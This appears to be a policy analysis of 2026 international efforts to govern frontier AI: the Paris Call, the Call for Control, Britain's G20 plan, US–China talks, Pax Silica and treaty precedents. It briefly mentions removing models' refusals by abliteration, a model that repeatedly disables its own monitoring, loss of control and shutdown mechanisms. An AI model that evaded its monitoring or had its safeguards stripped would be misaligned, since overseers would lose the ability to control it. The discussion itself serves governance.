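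The words "within their control" leave a gap, however, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both publish weights. The developers acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They wanted to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open weights, but did not agree how. The Seoul commitments contain less than this on the subject.

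| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 states and the European Commission | 9 states and 9 companies (Dutch list, 10 November) |
| Loss of control | Main subject | Named |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Not named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Through recent break-ins | Named |
| Independent testing | Mandatory before release | "As appropriate" |
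| Shutdown mechanisms | Not mentioned | Promised by developers |
| Serious incidents | Shared reports | Shared reports and rapid alerts |
| International institution | States should explore one | None; signatories will explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |
| Risk limits | Thresholds mentioned, none set | None |

The companies' participation seems to have weakened the commitment to independent testing most. In September, twenty governments had called for mandatory tests by evaluators with sufficient access. In November, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under that wording, developers could argue for keeping their current practices, even if they never invite outside testers. Nobody has published the drafts, so the governments might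 have softened the wording on their own, but a company would rarely sign a text requiring it to open its models to outsiders.

The companies also made commitments that governments could not have made for them, most importantly on shutdown mechanisms. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to work on governance structures with independent oversight. Governments in turn promised to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including the companies' employees.

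A further promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so its strength depends on the country. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The promise requires much less in the United States, home of leading developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, where Congress has passed no comparable law and the government's review framework is voluntary. As in Gilligan's model, each party can have different duties, but here nobody negotiated how strict those duties should be.

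The companies' signatures still give the Paris Call more reach than its nine states could alone. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading developers, signed although the US government did not. Their signatures only partly substitute for its consent. No law obliges the companies to keep their word, and both have already rewritten safety policies to allow for what competitors do. If Washington objected to a particular test or disclosure, they would probably comply, as they did when US officials suspended or delayed their models earlier in the year.

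Google, Meta and China did not sign. Google and Meta were not refusing safety pledges in general, since both had joined the White House accord on outside auditors six weeks earlier. It may have mattered that the US government sponsored the accord but stayed out of the Paris text. A developer that signed in Paris must still compete with Google, with no assurance from the text that Google will accept the same constraints.

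The two coalitions overlap less than their shared subject would suggest. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both the September list and the Dutch list of November. Germany, Singapore, Australia and Kenya are only on the first, while France, Britain and Japan are only on the second. Together the lists name 24 states, including every G7 member except Italy and the United States. Britain, France and Japan may have preferred a text without a new international institution, or they may not have been ready in September. Hosts also like to have their own declaration. Governments that agree on the danger now have two texts to follow up, with different signatories and different promises.

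### Whether limits can wait

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc's report pointed to the absence of shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every developer had to stop. For example, the signatories could have agreed that nobody may release a model that enables a person without scientific training to produce a dangerous virus, or continue training one that repeatedly disables its own monitoring. Without such limits, each company sets its own thresholds. A promise to install a shutdown mechanism is also incomplete without an agreement on when to use it, because a company could keep the promise without ever shutting anything down.

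The main defence is that assessment and incident reporting should come before limits. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) listed the three as independent public assessment of models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. A limit means little until testers can measure whether a model has crossed it. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds at some dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. If one institute measures 6 per cent and another 14 on the same model, the developer will cite the first result and its critics the second. The network of AI safety institutes found that even the way testers simulate an agent's tools changes the agent's score. Common methods and a public repository of tests would narrow such gaps, and incident reports would show which limits are worth having.

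Reporting can also last without enforcement more easily than limits can. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, exchange warnings. The Paris signatories wanted companies and governments to warn each other too, and governments to warn one another, which could help a ministry whose systems are the next target.

The trouble with this defence is that governments have postponed setting limits before, and the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds then lapsed. The Paris Call sets no date for its signatories to move from measuring risks to limiting them. Incident reports are also less useful against an irreversible loss of control than against cyberattacks, because it might be too late to act after the first serious incident. Governments can set a rough limit before they can measure risks perfectly, as they set speed limits before there were reliable speed cameras, provided that somebody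 can revise it. So CeSIA's criticism seems right about the November text, but the French sequence would be reasonable if it had a second step with a deadline.

### What middle powers can bring to bear

Neither coalition includes the United States or China, so the member states depend on whatever influence they have over developers elsewhere. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in August 2026, urged Britain to make "coalitions of the willing" a general goal of its foreign policy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who signed both texts, has also called for coalitions built issue by issue "with partners who share enough common ground to act together", as quoted in a paper on William Hague's website.

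The most obvious lever is the market, since a developer will accept a condition on sales if meeting it costs less than losing the customers. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $300 million a year, mostly by delaying releases, and each of twenty countries brings it $50 million in yearly profit. If one country demanded the test alone, the developer would leave that country. If all twenty demanded the same test, they would be worth $1 billion together, and the developer would comply. But if each insisted on its own test at the same price, the tests would cost $6 billion, and the developer would leave all twenty. The commitments to common standards in both texts could therefore turn many small markets into one large one.

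The size of the market also limits what its members can ask. A developer would not accept a six-month pause that cost it 5 billion dollars to keep a billion in sales, just as the regions in Nordhaus's model preferred paying the tariff to accepting a carbon price of $100. Market rules work poorly for models that people can download free, and they don't affect a system that a company uses only internally unless the company expects to sell something later.

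Testing capacity is different because its value lies in information. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time of the report, saying that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and she named France, Germany and Canada as partners. A government that can test a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's claims, and it can share its findings with allies that have no testers. But the institute needs access to models, which a developer or the US government could withdraw. Testing capacity is also scarce, as Kenya's limited part in the institutes' joint tests showed.

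A few middle powers can use their place in the supply chain to influence frontier development before any model reaches the market. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call for Control, hosts a large data centre under the OpenAI-led Stargate initiative. A host country could require a developer to prove that its shutdown mechanism works before training a frontier model there, a stage that market rules miss. But countries compete to host such centres, and a developer facing this condition in Abu Dhabi could build somewhere else. The Netherlands already controls exports of chip-making machines, but so far the purpose has been to restrict rivals' technology. Using those controls to demand safety tests from an ally's companies would be a much bigger step.

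A Chatham House research paper from February 2026, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, helps to explain why states might hesitate. It describes four routes for a country that cannot achieve full technological independence: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or combine suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Specialising and pooling strengthen a coalition's bargaining position, but aligning weakens it, because a government that relies on American models has more to lose by imposing conditions on their makers. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* listed Britain's technical talent, safety capability and standing among middle powers as assets. It recommended using them to ensure that British access to AI remained in the interests of both Washington and the leading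 developers. That may be a sound plan for access, but a government that followed it would hesitate to obstruct an American release.

Several think tanks have argued that middle powers can make up for their individual weakness by cooperating. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concluded from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argued that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommended partnerships in which each member contributes a different strength instead of seeking independence, which none can achieve.

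Much of this work concerns a country's freedom to choose its own technology rather than its power to restrain someone else's. A group of states could pool its computing power, buy from several suppliers and still have no say over how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada will not win the race for ever larger models and should collaborate on putting AI to use instead. Following that advice would make middle powers more valuable customers and so increase their market leverage, but they might also spend their meetings on adoption, as the G7 did at Kananaskis in 2025.

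Middle powers have been most effective as conveners. Norway and Finland won support from leaders on five continents for a text about human control, and Macron brought a US cabinet member and two of the leading developers into the same discussion. The French summit of 2025 had sidelined the Seoul commitments, but in 2026 the French presidency cited them as groundwork for cooperation. The summer's incidents probably did most to cause this change, but it also mattered that the host was willing to make use of them. A convener can also choose whom to invite and what to discuss, but it cannot make an invited government sign, as Bessent's attendance showed.

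### Britain's plan for the G20

Both coalitions kept to frontier safety largely because governments that disliked the subject stayed out. As a result, neither text covers most frontier development. Britain plans to take the subject to the G20 in 2027 to try to win the missing signatures. The G20 is a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, and its members include the United States and China.

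In the same week as the Call for Control, which Britain had not signed, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the idea of seeking a global AI deal through Britain's G20 presidency. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker for the agreement. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observed that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and urged Britain to advance that cooperation. After the meeting on 9 November, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to bring international AI norms to the G20.

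Burnham gave more of his reasons to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". There was also evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. That is a problem for every text that relies on evaluation, including Burnham's own proposal, because passing current tests may reveal little about future models.

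The government called its proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) said it included human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These are close to what the two autumn coalitions had already accepted, so Britain would not have to invent a programme. The difficulty is the G20's membership. Only eight of its 19 member states appear on the September list of the Call for Control or the Dutch list of the Paris Call: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia. G20 leaders usually issue their declarations by consensus, so any of these countries could weaken the text.

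Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, described the plan on 4 December as both a "coalition of the willing" and an international pact. The plan rests on four principles of oversight. The article listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Britain can form a coalition of the willing quickly because most of one already exists. A pact that both the United States and China accept would probably take longer and require less.

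Britain could ask the whole G20 to accept the least demanding measures, such as reporting serious incidents, and invite willing members to go further on independent testing. It would then avoid choosing between a strong text and a broad one, but the strictest rules would not cover the states that matter most to them. The opposite risk is that a British prime minister eager for a successful summit accepts a declaration that mentions human control but requires nothing, just as the New Delhi declaration required nothing on frontier safety.

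Britain may also weaken its position by seeking international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation. The government chose this order despite pressure from members of parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described the decision on 2 December). Waiting has some logic, since a British law might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees, and developers might delay releases in a market of modest size. But Britain would be asking other governments to require independent checks that it does not require, and it would have no domestic rule to fall back on if the talks failed. If it legislated during its presidency and matched its tests to the European Union's, developers would face one set of requirements across a much larger market, whether or not the United States and China signed.

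## Groups that include the rival and groups that exclude it

The United States and China signed neither of the autumn coalitions' texts. In the same months, the United States took part in two small groups of its own. In one, it talks only with China. In the other, the Pax Silica alliance, it works with friendly governments to protect the supply of chips and other AI inputs, largely against China. Only the first group includes the main competitor, so comparing the two gives some idea of what a small group gains and loses by leaving its rival out.

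### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that the US and Chinese governments had cooperated far less on AI than their universities and companies had. Their presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023, and officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the two governments' accounts of the meeting covered only the decision itself. Under that narrower commitment, a president could keep the final decision and still act on a false alarm from an AI early-warning system.

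The Trump administration took up the subject in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treated this as a sign that even these two powers were converging.

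Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced written terms on AI. The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council published the Chinese version a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a communication channel for incidents. The American version uses "SI" (for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI) where the Chinese version uses "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. The rest matches almost phrase for phrase, so officials probably negotiated it together.

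Neither version defines an incident, names the office that would take the call or sets a deadline for making it. The terms on AI also leave out Bessent's protocol on terrorists. Other results of the visit were more specific. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications, which could help if an AI system caused a clash between their forces.

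Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. On 20 November, Bessent described the leaders' agreement on military AI to CNBC in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). These promises differ, because a drone that chooses its own target in a border skirmish would break the first, but a government could argue that it does not break the second.

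Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

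| Occasion | In both governments' written accounts | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026 | | Bessent: a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, a next exchange by or in November, and an incident channel | |
| November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions | Bessent: human involvement in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails". China: AI "always under human control" |

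The subjects are well chosen. A protocol on terrorists would address AI help with biological weapons, and the governments could use an incident channel to warn each other about a cyberattack or an AI system that nobody can stop. But neither the dialogue nor the channel commits either government to change how its companies build or release models.

### Why two governments might be enough

The United States and China have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a rule that both enforced would cover most frontier development even if no other country joined. Some draft treaties start from these two states for that reason. Two parties also have only one relationship to manage, and neither could blame a third country if the agreement failed or expect others to make up for its own lack of restraint.

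The two governments' domestic rules already overlap. According to GCSP's commentary, which draws on a report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, four concerns recur across political systems: cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. All but manipulation are frontier safety priorities, though the commentary describes loss of control as the most debated.

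Lawmakers and standards bodies also use similar computing thresholds to define frontier models. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more. South Korea's AI law uses about the same figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable one. The commentary suggests an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, which governments would revise as training methods improve.

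American and Chinese rules on testing and reporting also overlap. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, requires tests for extreme risks before release. A New York law gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting.

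It is easy to read too much into GCSP's list. The US order rejects compulsory licensing, the congressional bill is a draft, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. Agreement on which models deserve attention also leaves open what must happen when one fails a test. However, the overlap could fill some of the gaps in the September terms. The commentary proposes a shared list of reportable incidents, including stolen model weights, cyberattacks an AI system carries out on its own, and significant loss of control. The two governments could adopt such a list for their channel without changing much domestic law.

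Stolen weights would probably be the hardest item, because each government might suspect the other of the theft. Reporting a loss of control would also be awkward, since an American official would have to tell Beijing that a leading US company could not manage its own model. Governments have accepted this kind of awkwardness when the alternative was worse.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues give examples from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States also benefited when Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the warheads. The two countries later worked together on methods of checking each other's nuclear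 tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements.

Safety research on AI is harder to separate from the technology itself. The paper identifies four risks in sharing it with a rival:

1. The work may make AI more capable everywhere. For example, training a model on human ratings makes it better behaved, but also more useful.
2. It may help the rival more than the country sharing it.
3. It may reveal secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires testers who know how to build one.
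4. It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden back door in software that the two countries develop together.

The researchers compared four areas of technical safety work against these risks and cautiously concluded that two may suit rivals best: shared protocols and verification, which means ways of checking what another party is doing with AI. They did not try to measure how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. Still, there is a gap in the September terms, because the published terms on AI do not mention verification even though it is among the safest subjects for rivals to work on.

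The Open Skies Treaty suggests how to make inspection tolerable. It let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. An agreement on data centres could work similarly, with the host checking the inspectors' measuring devices before they go in.

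### What two governments cannot supply

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training their largest models for six months. If both comply, each gains 3. A country that secretly continues gains 5 if it goes undetected, but nothing if it is caught, because the pause then ends. If the chance of detection is above 40 per cent, the expected gain from cheating is less than 3, so each country does better by complying. Imperfect inspections may therefore be enough. But if each government thinks a secret lead would be worth 20, inspectors must have at least an 85 per cent chance of detecting cheating. The more decisive a government expects frontier AI to be, the better the verification has to be, and the two countries currently have no verification.

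Secrecy is another problem. Governments that depend on the outcome learned of the Shenzhen understanding from an American television interview, and they cannot press either party to keep a promise whose wording they have never seen. In private, though, two rivals may admit problems to each other that they would deny in front of 191 other states. The usual compromise in arms control is to negotiate in private and publish the result. The two governments did this in September but not after Shenzhen.

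The dialogue also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi spoke in Washington of keeping the technology under human control. A new president or a quarrel over trade could end the dialogue without either government having to withdraw from anything. The OECD's staff kept the G7's reporting framework going, but the dialogue has no secretariat to do the same.

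Other countries have no say in it, although they share the danger. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argued that Western policymakers see only two players and so miss the governance that other bodies are building. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and NATO, and found that the bodies were arriving at similar priorities by different methods. He expects such agreement to last longer than a negotiated one, which can collapse when a government changes.

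This is a fair warning against assuming that the rest of the world has no part to play. But most of the shared priorities Turbov lists concern matters such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection, jobs, climate and health. He also lists security cooperation, but the evidence does not show these bodies restraining frontier developers, which only a few governments are in a position to do. Smaller states could still help a US–China agreement work, for instance by hosting inspectors or by refusing to host projects that had moved abroad to escape it.

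### An alliance built to win a race

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that its purpose was for the United States to win the AI race by having the best technology, the largest share of the world market, and secure supply chains. He said that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

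Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. India and Brazil were not in the initial grouping (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*), but India joined later. The European Union signed the founding declaration on 25 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)), the day the alliance opened its second summit in Washington. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and 35 economies that signed a statement on AI opportunity at the summit. Helberg argued there that governments should favour growth over restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

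A smaller group went further on 15 November, when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which closely follows the State Department's release, lists the partners as Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times on the day, counted only eight. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow within days.

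The signatories agreed on two kinds of asset to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge whose theft could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
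- cooperation on supply chains for AI
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The State Department's account of the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions no obligation for members to test models for dangerous capabilities, make sure that people can shut them down, or stop work at any level of risk. Members recognised in the declaration that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but this does not oblige them to act. They mostly use "security" to mean protecting AI from other countries, whereas the frontier safety priorities concern protecting people from AI. The two aims overlap only in preventing the theft of model weights. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, so a working group that improved the security of AI developers would reduce a catastrophic risk even if its members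 were thinking only about China.

The declaration also has little legal force. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) described it as political cooperation that creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Funding is uncertain too. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much had been appropriated or spent.

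Pax Silica matters because its members include the country that designs most advanced chips, several that make the chips or the machines and materials they require, and Gulf states with the money and energy for data centres. Together they could make staying outside very expensive, as tariffs were meant to do in Nordhaus's climate club. For one of the alliance's projects, the State Department has invited bids of up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would begin in Panama and use cryptographic records to verify sensitive cargo. Enforcing an agreement that limits models by the computing power used to train them would require knowing where the chips are, and a system like this could help to track them.

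*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. China has an obvious interest in making this argument, and a private understanding between Beijing and Washington includes even fewer countries. People in partner countries have also opposed the alliance. Focal News reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos had protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

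### Whether leverage has to come first

The best-known case for leaving China out comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls it an "entente strategy". Democracies would seek "a clear advantage" in powerful AI by securing their supply chain, expanding quickly and denying rivals chips and the equipment to make them. They would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported them. Eventually, even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

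He returned to the idea in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the plan. Governments would require outside tests of models above a computing threshold. They could block models that posed unacceptable risks of cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control, or that could speed the growth of these dangers by automating research. Abroad, a coalition of democracies would coordinate its rules, share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Universal participation would come later.

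Ryan welcomed the domestic half of Amodei's plan and rejected the international half. He argued that a pathogen designed with a model's help would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including places that members do not already trust. He pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system were designed for rivals as well as friends. Poorer countries, some of them among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks, appear in the plan only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan proposed that the UN General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI and that the most exposed states help set the standards.

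Ryan's strongest point is about inspection. Two of China's leading developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework. A coalition without China would add rules for developers that mostly have some already. It could not obtain the restraint the world most lacks, that of China's developers, and China would have less reason to let inspectors in if it felt encircled. Ryan's alternative also has a weakness, since a General Assembly process could not oblige China or the United States to accept inspection, and the United States rejects global governance of AI outright.

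Supporters of a coalition reasonably reply that China will not accept inspection out of goodwill, so other countries need something to bargain with. Suppose that a country without imported chips loses 10 in the first year, and that this loss falls by 2 each year as its own factories improve. Accepting inspections would mean a loss of 7. The country would accept inspections in exchange for chips in the first two years, when refusing would mean losing 10 and then 8, but not in the third, when it would lose only 6. A coalition therefore needs leverage before it can bargain, and has to strike the bargain before that leverage runs out.

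This answer holds only if somebody makes the offer. Washington has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Bucknall and colleagues describe those controls as a way to protect an American advantage. The published September terms on AI do not link chips to safety. Under Amodei's 2024 offer, rivals would receive AI's benefits if they gave up the competition, a much larger concession than letting inspectors into a data centre. A government that expects its rival to demand that it stop competing has little reason to negotiate over testing. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for coordination between the United States and China, though he had not abandoned restrictions on chips.

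Pax Silica chooses members for their place in the supply chain, not because they are democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies that joined because of what they can supply, while Canada, a democracy that has a frontier developer and signed both autumn texts, is outside. This matters more for legitimacy than for leverage, because the alliance cannot claim to speak for shared values.

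Some members could try to add a safety condition. Of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had joined the Call for Control, and Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call. They could propose that the working group on security and resilience also cover testing and shutdown, or that members sell advanced chips only to developers that meet agreed standards. But the United States convened the alliance to lead in AI, and such a condition would affect American developers first.

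In November 2026, the group with the strongest means of penalising outsiders existed to win a competition, and its members had accepted no duty to reduce catastrophic risk. The United States and China, the two governments with the greatest reach, had a few lines on a dialogue and an incident channel, and an understanding on military AI that one side had described on television. The United States belongs to both groups, and the San Francisco signing and Bessent's account of Shenzhen came less than a week apart. It is best placed to offer China chips in return for verified restraint, but its published terms with China so far contain no such offer.

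## Starting small and opening up later

A few states can agree on strict rules first and bring in the rest later, as the founders of the ozone treaty did. Most detailed plans for an international agreement on frontier AI follow this sequence, as did two older regimes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, began as a draft by two rivals and now includes almost every state. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has only about 40 members, but countries all over the world follow its standards.

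### Two ways for a small group's rules to spread

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, at a disarmament conference in Geneva with fewer than twenty states. Under the treaty, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and every other party had to renounce them. Governments without nuclear weapons could not remove that division, but they won several changes over the next few months. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and they accepted an initial term of 25 years instead of the unlimited term they had proposed.

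The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty took effect in March 1970, once Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it, and it now has about 190 parties. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

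In return for renouncing weapons, members gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who wants to copy parts of this system for AI, explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state unless it complies with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency was founded in 1957, but its early rules covered only research and small power reactors, and governments settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. The agency now has 178 members.

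Belfield acknowledges that critics see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an unfair divide between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers do not disarm. The treaty is also a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because it mostly restrained states other than its drafters, whereas a frontier AI agreement would have to restrain companies in the United States and China.

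The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. The following year, its 16 founding members issued 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should check their customers. In June 2000 the task force published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, none of them members. The listing made foreign banks warier of doing business in those places, and governments changed their laws to get off the list. Russia was on the first list, came off in 2002 and became a member in 2003. By October 2006 the list was empty, though the task force has since introduced new "black" and "grey" lists.

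*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It adds that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so scholars still disagree about whether the rules reduce it. Because a country can pass every recommended law and still prosecute hardly anyone, the task force assesses results separately, against 11 outcomes. The lists have little effect on states with few banking links left to lose, such as Iran and North Korea, which have been on the black list for years.

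The listed governments had not written the standards or the list, and many called the process coercive. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose members included most of the listed countries, preferred assessments that countries had agreed to. In 2002 the task force suspended new listings while the three bodies tried out a joint assessment method. The task force also works through regional bodies, in which non-members assess one another. These arrangements give non-members some part in applying the rules but much less in writing them.

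### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues borrowed from the task force, and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, to design an International AI Organization. It would certify countries instead of companies. States that already regulate advanced AI would help others set up similar regulators. A group of aligned states would then found the organisation and agree on minimum standards. Its staff would check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by team members Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that "just a few major players" might be enough to begin.

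Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To obtain a certificate, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that do large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country too small to do this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The paper argues that trade law would probably permit the bans, because it allows measures needed to protect life or national security, as long as they are not disguised protectionism.

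The design cleverly makes enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the members that do it, so each leaves it to the others. Here, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, and with it its trade with the other members. Suppose ten members each do trade worth 1 with each of the others, and trade with an uncertified outsider would be worth 2 to each of them. A member that kept trading with the outsider would gain 2 and lose 9, so it enforces the ban.

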